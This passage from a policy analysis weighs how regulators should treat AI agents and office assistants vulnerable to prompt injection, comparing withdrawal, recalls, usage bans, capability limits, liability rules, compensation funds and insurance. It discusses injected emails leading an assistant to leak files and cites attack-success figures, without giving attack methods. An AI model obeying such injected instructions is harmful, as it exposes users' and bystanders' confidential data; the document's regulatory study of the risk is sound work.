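The most prominent test case in 2026 was OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read messages, open files and run commands. It therefore easily combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. In February, China's industry ministry warned that badly configured installations exposed users to attacks and data leaks. The Dutch data protection authority advised people and organizations not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems holding sensitive data. In March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing it on office computers.

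These measures were all aimed at users, as was the advice from the Australian, British and American cyber agencies to use agents only for low-risk tasks. No authority appears to have ordered an AI product withdrawn because of prompt injection or any other type of attack.

Withdrawing OpenClaw would also have achieved little, because users already had copies and anyone could have published the code again. Restricting its use in banks and government offices protected the places where an attack could do the most damage. A withdrawal could work for commercial agents that run on a manufacturer's servers, because the manufacturer could switch them off. In the EU, a more likely explanation for the lack of withdrawals of these agents is that the main legal powers do not yet apply, or do not cover ordinary office software.

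Data protection authorities can already stop an online AI service quickly and let it return once the company has made changes. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and new controls for users. The order concerned privacy law rather than an attack, though a software bug had recently exposed some users' data. If an AI office assistant kept leaking personal data, an authority could use the same power without deciding whether the assistant was high-risk.

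### What separated the recall from the other cases

Only the insulin pumps were recalled, and the lack of a fix, known harm and possible severity do not explain why. None of the four products had a complete fix at first, and the authorities had not confirmed any victims in any of the cases. An attack on a defibrillator could also be at least as deadly as one on a pump. Because the pumps were recalled without a confirmed victim, a manufacturer cannot assume that its product is safe from a recall until somebody has been hurt.

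The potential loss to users better explains these decisions. Pump patients could switch to a safer device without an operation, but defibrillator patients would have needed surgery, and computer users had almost nothing to switch to. The Contec monitor fell in between because a hospital could disconnect the dangerous part, its network connection, and still read the patient's heart rate at the bedside. The prospect of an update was another reason to leave the defibrillators and processors in use.

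Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and three of them involved medical devices regulated by the same agency. The number of devices may also have mattered, because replacing 4,000 pumps costs a manufacturer far less than replacing 750,000 defibrillators. The public record does not show how much weight Medtronic or the FDA gave to cost.

The office assistant most resembles the Contec monitor, because a company can disconnect it from outgoing mail and still use it to write drafts. Its competitors have the same weakness, as with Spectre processors, so changing suppliers may not help much. Unlike with processors, though, an office can give up the assistant, because staff can go back to reading the mail themselves. The warehouse would lose time and money without its robot, but giving up the robot would not require surgery, as giving up an implanted defibrillator would. A medical system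 that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations is harder to judge, because patients could be hurt if an attacker misled it or if a regulator withdrew it.

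## How should a regulator choose between withdrawal and proportionate limits?

The decisions about Medtronic's insulin pumps and defibrillators make most sense as a comparison between the harm an attack could do to patients and the harm they would suffer from losing the device. European and British law have formal tests for this kind of comparison. The tests generally favor limits over withdrawal if the limits work, but they differ on what should happen when a serious risk remains after the manufacturer has done everything practicable.

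### The EU's three steps

An EU authority that prohibits a product must respect the principle of proportionality. The Court of Justice set out the test in 1990 in *Regina v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (*Fedesa*). The prohibition must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, so an authority with several suitable measures must choose the least onerous. Finally, its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* (2012) quotes nearly the same test from an earlier judgment about financial charges, so a regulator cannot avoid the test by imposing a fee instead of a ban.

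Suppose a regulator wants to stop an office assistant from leaking clients' files. Withdrawal is clearly suitable, but whether it is necessary depends on how much protection the regulator wants. If the aim is to prevent every leak, only withdrawal is enough, because an attacker may find a way around any lesser limit. If the aim is to make leaks rare, requiring approval for messages to new recipients may be enough, in which case withdrawal fails the necessity test. A regulator could therefore justify almost any ban by setting a strict enough aim.

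The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) states that protective measures must not aim at zero risk. It also states that authorities should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or a safer substitute.

*Fedesa* shows how much freedom a legislature has. The EU had banned certain hormones in livestock farming although its member states disagreed about whether the hormones were harmful. According to Quimbee's case summary, *R v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food ex parte Fedesa*, the challengers argued against the ban at each step. They claimed that nobody could enforce it and that it had created a dangerous black market, that educating consumers would have worked better, and that the disadvantages outweighed any benefit. The court upheld the ban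 because the legislature had wide discretion in agricultural policy, so judges could overturn its choice only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate".

A legislature that barred AI agents from reading patients' mail might receive similar deference. A national authority that withdraws one company's assistant has less freedom, because it must also meet the conditions in the statute it relies on. The Market Surveillance Regulation, for example, requires that no other effective means be available to eliminate the serious risk.

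### Acting before the evidence is complete

Nobody has reliable figures for how often criminals attack office assistants, and a regulator that waited for such figures might wait for years. The precautionary principle allows it to act earlier. Under the Commission's version, someone must first have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and a scientific evaluation must have left the size of the risk uncertain. The Court of Justice accepted this reasoning in 1998, when it upheld a ban on British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis, before scientists knew how serious the danger to people was.

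Under the Commission's conditions, the authority must compare the likely consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, and must re-examine the measure as research progresses. It may also require the manufacturer to supply the missing evidence. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, the authority must decide this case by case and cannot extend this requirement to all products. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, since their makers must demonstrate safety before selling them.

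The Commission wrote mainly about the environment and human, animal and plant health. The principle therefore suits the warehouse robot or a system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations better than it suits an assistant whose worst failure is a leaked contract.

Critics mainly object to a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes this version as reversing the burden of proof and applying even when the threatened damage is neither serious nor irreversible. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The strong version would forbid a regulator from withdrawing the system that warns doctors and also from leaving it in use, since either choice could harm patients.

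That objection is convincing against the strong version of the principle but much weaker against the Commission's, which requires the authority to compare the two risks. This leaves a modest but useful principle, under which a manufacturer cannot defeat every measure by pointing out that the attack rate is unknown.

Some writers want more caution for AI. Lawfare defends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs and new risks or sacrifice large benefits. The maximin argument is weak for a single firm's office assistant, whose leaks are harmful but not catastrophic. It would be stronger if one model controlled equipment in thousands of hospitals.

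*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, argues that precautionary frameworks suit language models badly and prefers rules for specific applications. For prompt injection the two approaches are compatible, because a regulator can take precautions application by application. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) observes that each principle has its own interest groups in debates about AI. A regulator should therefore give little weight to which principle each side invokes and ask what each side expects to happen under each policy.

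### "Reasonably practicable" and the limit above it

Under British safety law, employers must consider each possible safety measure separately and take those that are "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice in "money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. The owner could omit a measure only by showing that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

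The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, can therefore require a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its staff on reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between, though it accepts a greater disproportion between cost and benefit when the risk is greater.

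Under this test, an AI manufacturer could not plead that it is too poor to afford a measure, and a practice that the whole industry follows may still fall short. Exall, in *Reasonable practicability*, notes that the defendant has to prove that it took all reasonably practicable steps. Bluff and Johnstone (2004), in *The Relationship Between ‘Reasonably Practicable’ and Risk Management Regulation*, quote Asquith as also saying that the owner must do the weighing before the accident. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty’s Inspector of Factories*, the House of Lords confirmed that the likelihood of the risk counts too, so a manufacturer may rely on a low attack rate if it has evidence of one.

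HSE's reading may be stricter than the law requires. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a claim for compensation, decided 25 years before Parliament passed the criminal statute that HSE enforces. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance.

*Edwards* also leaves a gap for flaws that have no fix. If no further measure exists, or every further measure is grossly disproportionate, the operator has complied, however large the remaining risk. HSE closes this gap with an upper limit on risk. The idea came from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inquiry's 1986 report recommended publishing guidelines on tolerable risk.

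HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. For a risk of death, the boundaries are:

| Annual risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops, whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Between that limit and 1 in 1,000,000 | The activity may continue if the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
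| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE usually asks for nothing more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

These figures are guidelines, and HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438. A robot that killed one in 2,000 of the workers around it each year would be within the limit, although it would be more than ten times as deadly as construction work. Staying below the limit is therefore weak evidence that a product is acceptable. Regulators also cannot yet estimate this risk for most robots. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) proposes mandatory testing and certification, which could supply some of the missing figures.

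The limit for the public applies to people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE had nuclear power in mind when it suggested the limits. Filling shelves faster is a much weaker reason to expose a shop's customers to risk, so they should not have to accept a risk anywhere near 1 in 10,000.

SafeWork NSW's *Reasonably practicable*, guidance from the regulator in New South Wales, expresses the same idea without a number. If a significant risk of serious injury remains after a business has considered all "affordable" controls, the regulator may expect it to stop the activity. A business that cannot afford a control the law requires should not carry on the activity.

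However, both regulators hesitate to stop an activity that is essential to a business. Under its guidance, HSE could not reject a design if the "very essence" of the business depended on it, though HSE expects such cases to be rare. An AI company might argue that acting without supervision is the essence of an agent, but an office assistant that only reads, sorts and drafts is still useful.

No comparable limit exists for confidential files. HSE's framework could in principle cover any hazard, but its numbers concern only deaths. A legislature could create a rough equivalent by capping how many people's records one assistant may reach in a session, so that even a fully successful attack could expose no more than that number.

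### A worked example

An invented example shows how a regulator might compare its options. An office assistant has 1,000,000 users and is worth $50 a year to each of them. Attackers target 2 percent of users a year, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs somebody $2,000. The 10,000 successful attacks therefore cost $20 million a year. The regulator could require the assistant to ask for confirmation before it sends anything. The requests would annoy users, reducing the annual benefit to $40 each, but only 10 percent of attacks would succeed.

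| | Free sale | Confirmation required | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual benefit | $50m | $40m | $0 |
| Loss if attackers target 2% of users | $20m | $4m | $0 |
| Net benefit | $30m | $36m | $0 |
| Loss if attackers target 20% of users | $200m | $40m | $0 |
| Net benefit | −$150m | $0 | $0 |

At the lower attack rate, the limited version is better than either withdrawal or unrestricted sale. If attacks rise tenfold, unrestricted sale does more harm than good, and the limited version does only as much good as harm.

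The net benefit for *N* users is *N*(*b* − *asL*), where *b* is the benefit to each user, *a* the share of users whom attackers target, *s* the share of attacks that succeed and *L* the loss from each success. Setting the net benefits of two options equal gives the value of *a* at which the better choice changes. Free sale is best if attackers target fewer than 1.25 percent of users, the limited version is best from there up to 20 percent, and withdrawal is best above that. The regulator therefore needs to judge only which of these ranges the share of users targeted falls in, not its exact value.

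The legal tests can give different results on the same figures. If attackers targeted only 1 percent of users, confirmation would cost $10 million in lost benefit and prevent $8 million in losses. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. A regulator that applied the *Edwards* test to this kind of harm would probably still require it, since $10 million is hardly grossly disproportionate to $8 million. The maximin result depends on the worst attack rate the regulator considers plausible. If that rate is 15 percent, the limited version still gains $10 million and maximin favors it. At 30 percent, it loses $20 million and maximin favors withdrawal.

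The result depends most on the assumption that confirmation works. In Anthropic's study of its programming agent, only 13.6 percent of testers refused a dangerous command. If users of the office assistant were no more careful, 43.2 percent of attacks would still succeed, the loss would be about $17.3 million, and the limited version would yield only $22.7 million. That is less than free sale would yield, because confirmation would inconvenience users while giving them little protection. With these figures, confirmation is worth requiring only if it brings the success rate below 25 percent. A regulator should see a rate that low in a test with ordinary users before imposing the requirement.

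### What the sum leaves out

Attackers respond to what they can earn. Suppose an attempt costs $50 and a success brings in $300. If half the attempts succeed, the attacker expects to receive $150 per attempt. If the limit lets only a tenth succeed, the expected return is $30 and the attack no longer pays, so the limit may prevent more loss than calculated. But if automation cuts the cost of an attempt to a few cents, attackers will continue and may send more. A regulator should therefore expect the 2 percent to change with the product's popularity and the cost of attacking it.

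A single attack can also hit every copy of a product at once. In the example, 10,000 losses are spread over the year. A 1 percent annual chance of one attack that costs each of the million users $2,000 has the same average annual loss, $20 million, but the attack itself would cost $2 billion. HSE believes society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one person each. For major industrial sites, it treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year, even if the risk to each person is small. A regulator should likewise be stricter with an assistant if one stolen administrator password or one malicious update could turn every copy against its users.

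The sum also ignores who gains and who loses. On average, free sale brings a user $50 and causes $20 of loss. A user who bore that loss might well accept it in exchange for the gain. If the user's clients bear it instead, they lose $20 for someone else's convenience, but the sum is the same. HSE's limit for the public is ten times as strict as its limit for workers. A similar distinction would make sense for AI agents, because most bystanders never agreed to the risk and many do not know it exists.

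A figure of $2,000 may be about right for a false invoice, but no dollar figure sensibly measures the harm of publishing someone's psychiatric records. A regulator that withdraws an assistant by mistake can allow it back next year, but nobody can make leaked records secret again. That difference justifies more caution than the average loss alone would justify, especially in the first years, when the regulator learns a good deal about the risk from each year of use.

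### The case for withdrawal

Supporters of withdrawal can argue that it gives manufacturers the strongest reason to look for a defense, because they can't sell their assistants until they find one. A company that can sell a vulnerable assistant as profitably as a secure one has little reason to pay for years of research.

This incentive is useful only if somebody can find a defense, and a perfect defense inside the model may be impossible. Withdrawal also cuts off the revenue that could pay for the research, as well as the logs that show how real attacks work. A limit creates a similar but weaker incentive. In the example, a defense that made confirmation unnecessary would be worth $10 million a year to users, and the manufacturer could charge them for part of that value. Because the incentive is weaker, though, a manufacturer may settle for the limited product and stop searching.

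A second argument for withdrawal is that free sale, and to some extent limited sale, makes other people bear the manufacturer's risk. The company decides how much danger is acceptable, its customers enjoy the product, and a patient who never heard of it loses her privacy. A compensation scheme can move some of the cost back to the company, so the argument is weaker where money can repair the damage. Compensation does little if the harm is permanent or the victim never finds out about it. The case for withdrawal is strong for products that mainly threaten bystanders in this way.

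### The case for limits

Withdrawal also harms people, although nobody can identify them. In the example, it eliminates $36 million of net benefit a year at the lower attack rate. That loss may be tolerable for an assistant that saves office workers time, but a similar loss is harder to accept for a system that protects patients.

If a product is withdrawn, people may also switch to something worse. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads companies to use a more hazardous one. If half of the assistant's users switched to a free agent with no protection, and attackers still targeted 2 percent of them and succeeded half the time, the losses would be $10 million, two and a half times the loss from the limited version. But a hospital can largely control what runs on its machines, so the argument is weaker there than for a product that people use at home. The argument would also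 justify keeping almost any dangerous product as long as a more dangerous one was available. A regulator should accept it only with evidence that users would switch.

Defenders of limits add that nearly all software has known flaws. That is a good argument against withdrawing every product with an unfixed flaw, but it does not show that a particular product should stay on sale, because flaws vary greatly in how easily outsiders can exploit them.

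On balance, regulators should normally choose limits over withdrawal, provided the limits have been tested and protect bystanders as well as customers. If a manufacturer cannot show that its limits work, the example's comparison between $36 million and nothing no longer holds, and the regulator loses its main reason for preferring limits.

### Measures between free sale and withdrawal

A regulator can ban a particular use and leave the product on sale. For example, it could prohibit AI agents from reading mailboxes that receive patients' records but allow them to summarize supplier newsletters. Such a ban protects the people with the most to lose and is easy for a hospital to understand. But it depends on deployers to obey it, and uses change over time. An assistant introduced in the purchasing department may be reading patient referrals a year later because staff found it convenient.

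A capability limit is part of the product, so it protects people even if a deployer is careless. The regulator might require that an assistant get approval before sending a file to a new address, or that a separate controller stop a robot when a person comes close. The regulator should specify the result and let the manufacturer choose the technique, because attackers may find a channel that a detailed technical rule does not mention. Capability limits also affect customers who do not need them, such as a firm whose assistant handles only published material and so gains little from an approval step.

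An ordinary product stays on sale until an authority proves that it should be withdrawn, but under a time-limited permission, sales must stop on a fixed date unless the manufacturer has shown by then that the product is still acceptable. The Commission ties the length of precautionary measures more to the progress of knowledge than to the passage of time, so a permission could also end early if someone published a new attack. This system suits new products best, because withdrawal is much less disruptive before thousands of offices have reorganized their work around an assistant. The authority also needs enough staff to read the evidence, or renewal will become automatic.

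Regulators sometimes license activities even when the measured risk is low. Britain introduced licenses for commercial providers of certain adventure activities after four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, although HSE describes the historic risk of death as low. The public expected a very high standard from organizations that took charge of children. It might expect the same from an AI agent that handles children's medical records, even if the average loss is small.

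A technology-forcing deadline sets a date by which an industry must reach a standard it cannot yet meet. The best-known example is the 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same share a year later. The carmakers said they could not do it and asked for another year. The Environmental Protection Agency refused, but in 1973 a federal appeals court made it reconsider, partly because wrongly refusing a delay could disrupt car production and do more damage than wrongly granting one.

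The agency then allowed the extra year and set interim standards. The deadline still worked in part, since manufacturers fitted most 1975-model cars with catalytic converters, which remove much of the pollution from the exhaust. But Congress postponed the final standards again. Those for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect only around 1980, and the original target for nitrogen oxides did not take effect until the 1990s.

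Carmakers had a promising technology to develop, but any deadline for a complete defense against prompt injection would be a guess. A deadline would make more sense for improving designs such as CaMeL, which block many attacks but also prevent agents from completing some useful tasks. The regulator could set a maximum success rate for adaptive attacks and a minimum share of ordinary tasks that the agent must complete. It should also choose a penalty it would be willing to impose. The threat to halt car production was too drastic to be credible. Switching off automatic sending in assistants that miss the deadline would be unpopular but feasible.

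### What evidence should trigger each measure

| Measure | Evidence that should trigger it | Evidence that should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Adaptive attackers can cause a specific serious harm, and tests show that the limit prevents most of it | A defense survives adaptive testing with the function switched on |
| Ban on a use | In that use, the harm would be grave or permanent, or would fall on people who get no benefit, and capability limits do not prevent it | Tests in that setting show that a new design prevents the harm |
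| Time-limited permission | The attack rate is unknown, but the worst plausible harm is limited and mostly reversible | Enough incident data to justify ordinary sale or a stricter measure |
| Technology-forcing deadline | A prototype or competitor comes close to the standard, and existing limits cost users a lot | The industry meets the standard, or research shows that it cannot |
| Withdrawal | With the best available limits in force, the expected harm exceeds the benefit or the risk of death is above the tolerable limit, or the limits have failed in practice | The manufacturer presents a changed product that passes the same tests |
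| Recall | Units already in use meet the test for withdrawal, and removing or disabling them would do less harm than leaving them | Owners have replaced, repaired or disabled the dangerous units |

A regulator should require more proof for measures that would do more damage if they were mistaken. A credible demonstration by independent researchers is enough to justify suspending automatic sending for a few weeks, because the manufacturer can restore the function in a day if the researchers were wrong. Before ordering a recall of robots that a warehouse relies on, a regulator should want tests of that robot model in realistic conditions and an estimate of what the warehouse would use instead. If a manufacturer refuses to supply test results, the regulator should be willing to act on less evidence, since otherwise the company would gain by not testing.

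On present evidence, the regulator should limit the office assistant's ability to send files to new recipients and ban its use in mailboxes that receive medical records. A time-limited permission would suit its other functions until authorities have a few years of reports about real attacks. The warehouse robot should have its separate controller from the start and stay out of shops. If testers could still make the robot crush people's hands with every protection switched on, the regulator should withdraw that model.

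## Who should bear the losses if the product stays in use?

A regulator that leaves the office assistant on sale, even with limits, accepts that some attacks will succeed. If nobody else has to pay, the client whose file leaked bears the loss. The rule on who pays also affects how many vulnerable products a manufacturer sells and how hard it looks for a defense.

### Why the price may leave out the harm

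*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes the care a company takes from its level of activity, meaning how much it sells or does. Under a negligence rule, the company pays for the harm it causes only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Shavell gives the example of a taxi business. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under the negligence rule they owe nothing for these accidents, so fares cover only the cost of running the taxis, and people take more rides than they would if fares also covered the injuries. Courts could in theory ask whether a trip should have taken place at all, but he doubts that they know enough to decide how much driving is right.

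The same problem arises with an AI product if no further precaution would help. In the earlier example, the unrestricted office assistant caused an average loss of $20 per user a year. Suppose courts find that the manufacturer takes enough care in selling this version, that it costs $25 a year to supply, and that competition keeps the price down to the manufacturer's costs. Suppose also that there are a million possible customers, and that the values they place on it are spread evenly from $0 to $100, so the average is still $50.

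| | Negligence rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Annual price | $25 | $45 |
| Customers | 750,000 | 550,000 |
| Losses from attacks | $15m | $11m |
| Who pays for them | The victims | The manufacturer's customers, through the price |
| Benefit minus supply costs and losses | $13.1m | $15.1m |

If *c* is the cost of supply and *l* the expected loss per user, the price is *c* under the negligence rule and *c* + *l* under strict liability. The 200,000 customers who drop out at the higher price valued the assistant at less than its full cost of $45, so society is $2 million better off without those sales.

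Strict liability also encourages precautions. If confirmation works as well as the earlier example assumed, it reduces the expected loss by $16, from $20 to $4, and the user's benefit by $10. A manufacturer that had to pay for the losses would add confirmation without an order from a regulator.

The argument depends on who suffers the loss. Customers who know the risk and bear it themselves will count the $20 as part of the price, and Shavell shows that the negligence rule then works just as well. But a law firm's client does not buy the assistant, so her expected loss does not affect the firm's decision unless the firm or the manufacturer has to pay for it. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for harm to bystanders. EU law already imposes it for their physical injuries, but usually not for leaked files.

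Shavell also points out that companies will spend too little on safety research if courts do not treat research as part of due care. In prompt injection cases, if a court asks only whether a manufacturer used the available measures, the manufacturer has little reason to look for better ones.

### Objections to strict liability

Victims can also affect the risk. If pedestrians always receive compensation, they have less reason to avoid dangerous roads. Shavell proves that no liability rule can give both sides the right incentive, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. A company that could recover every loss from the assistant's manufacturer would have less reason to keep confidential files away from the assistant. A court could reduce the award to a company that ignored the recommended settings, but this would not discourage the company from overusing the assistant.

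The objection is weak for bystanders. Shavell argues that strict liability suits distinctive, risky activities whose victims are going about their ordinary lives, and a patient who emails her doctor is such a victim. Some courts also require the activity to be uncommon, which would exclude AI office assistants once most offices had one. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against that limit. A common product can do more total harm than a rare one, so its popularity is a poor reason to leave the cost of that harm out of its price.

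Manufacturers may also be unable to pay. Suppose a product has 1 million users, and the expected loss of $20 per user comes from a 1 percent annual chance of one attack that costs $2 billion. A manufacturer with $100 million can lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $1 million a year, or $1 per user. The price would include only $1 of the $20, and most victims would go unpaid.

Strict liability could drive useful products off the market, but a fall in sales alone is not a reason to reject it. In the example, the lost customers gained less from the assistant than it cost. The objection is stronger for a system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Many of its benefits go to patients who do not buy it, so a price that includes all of the harm may be too high. Shavell also assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run. If legal costs added another $20 per user,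 the price would be $65, and people who should have the assistant would go without it.

Finally, a manufacturer may avoid looking for flaws because its test reports could help claimants. This objection is stronger against a negligence rule, under which a manufacturer that knew of a danger looks more careless than one that did not. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays whether or not it knew, and saves money by finding the flaw first. But it may hope that without the report nobody can prove that its assistant leaked the file. A legislature could bar claimants from using a manufacturer's own tests to prove carelessness but let them use those tests to prove what happened.

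### Vaccine injuries

Some vaccines cause rare injuries that no amount of care can prevent. In 1986, after lawsuits led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines, the US Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) describes the program's aims as maintaining access to vaccines and compensating the people they injure.

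A tax of 75 cents a dose, more for combined vaccines, funds the program. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes public policy, puts the fund's balance at about $4.6 billion. An injured person files a petition with a federal court and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury meets the conditions in an official table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. If it does not meet those conditions, the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. The program pays medical expenses and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

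People must apply to the program first, but they can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, so PolicyRisk exaggerates slightly when it calls manufacturers immune from liability. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue over a vaccine's design. This protection resembles comment k's rule for unavoidably unsafe medicines, except that victims can seek compensation from a fund.

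HRSA, the federal agency that runs the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that the court had compensated 13,310 petitioners and dismissed 13,360 petitions by August 2026. The program has paid about $5.6 billion, more than a tenth of it to lawyers. Petitions take two to three years to decide on average, so a no-fault system is not necessarily quick.

The tax adds roughly the right amount to the price. Awards since fiscal year 2006 total about $3.5 billion, or around 60 cents per dose distributed from 2006 to 2024. But a manufacturer that makes its vaccine safer pays the same tax as before. This matters less for vaccines, which regulators examine before sale, than it would for AI assistants, most of which need no approval. In the 2025 attack competition, the most vulnerable model failed seventeen times as often as the most resistant one. A levy on assistants should therefore depend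 on each product's results against adaptive attackers.

A fund of this type could compensate the victim of a prompt injection without identifying the criminal. It would have more trouble verifying claims than a vaccine fund does. A client may never learn that an assistant leaked her file, whereas people know when they have had a vaccine. A dishonest user could also send a malicious email to his own assistant and claim for the damage. The fund would need access to the manufacturer's logs and might have to exclude users' own financial losses. It would also have to adjust the levy quickly, since attacks could increase tenfold in a year.

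A second federal program, for emergency countermeasures such as COVID-19 vaccines, shows how little victims may receive when the law protects manufacturers from lawsuits. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the program had found only 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible for compensation, less than 2 percent. Many of the others may have been late or unsupported. Still, a legislature should not take away the right to sue an AI manufacturer until it is confident that the replacement will pay valid claims.

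### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a different problem, an accident so large that no operator could pay for it. The Act requires nuclear plants to carry insurance and limits what the industry must pay for one accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. The owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, at an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident costs more than that coverage, every participating reactor's owner pays an equal share of the excess afterwards, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15 billion. A possible surcharge of 5 percent would bring the total for both layers to more than $16 billion. Congress would decide whether to provide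 anything beyond that.

Insurers have paid far less than this limit so far. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 draft report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, counts $522 million in losses and expenses from 1957 to 2018. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island accounted for about $71 million, all from the first layer. But the losses from a worse accident could be many times the limit. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage.

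The liability limit weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, because the price of nuclear power leaves out any harm above the limit. Other parts of the arrangement encourage safety. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that insurers adjust each reactor's premium to its operating record, although size and location usually matter more. Each owner may also have to pay for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a reason to care about its competitors' safety. In a serious accident, the operators and their insurers waive most legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove fault.

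Such a scheme can cover deliberate attacks. The nuclear policies cover sabotage and terrorism, although the insurers rely on the US government to reinsure the terrorism risk. Arceneaux and colleagues expect that, without that support, the insurers would probably replace each policy's separate limit with one limit shared by the whole industry. An AI scheme could likewise pay the victims of a criminal's email and leave the fund to pursue the criminal.

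The second layer fits prompt injection less well. After an accident at one nuclear plant, the owners of the others can normally still pay. If hundreds of AI products use the same model, one attack could hit them all, and the companies meant to cover each other's losses would all need help at the same time. Another problem is that the Act covers bodily injury and property damage, and courts have rejected claims for emotional distress alone. A legislature that copied its definitions would exclude most people whose confidential files leaked.

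### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Private insurance could put the expected loss into the price without a public fund, but many existing policies are unclear about whether they cover losses caused by AI. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are resolving this ambiguity more often by excluding AI losses than by expressly covering them.

In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any trained system able to create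 "content or responses". An insurer could argue that the definition includes the language model in the warehouse robot and refuse to pay for the worker's crushed foot.

The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for other policies, including those that cover directors and professional errors. Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use such clauses. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expects them to spread quickly to most types of insurance, but says broad exclusions make policies harder to sell.

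Cyber insurers, whose policies are more likely to cover a leak by an office assistant, have been less restrictive. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply. Cover is least certain when an agent causes a loss using access that the company gave it. After a prompt injection, the policyholder can at least point to an outside attacker. However, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the insurer and policyholder may disagree about whether the attack counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system.

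Companies can also buy insurance specifically for AI. Claims Journal reports that Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for risks such as false output and poor model performance. Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage*, a page promoting the insurer's own product, lists prompt injection among the threats that many older cyber policies do not mention. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, mostly using insurers' public statements. They warn that their results describe what insurers claim to cover, not what insurers would pay. A buyer should therefore ask for a clause that names prompt injection.

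#### One flaw, many claims

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, they will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every customer uses the same model and one attack hits them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion. The average annual payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

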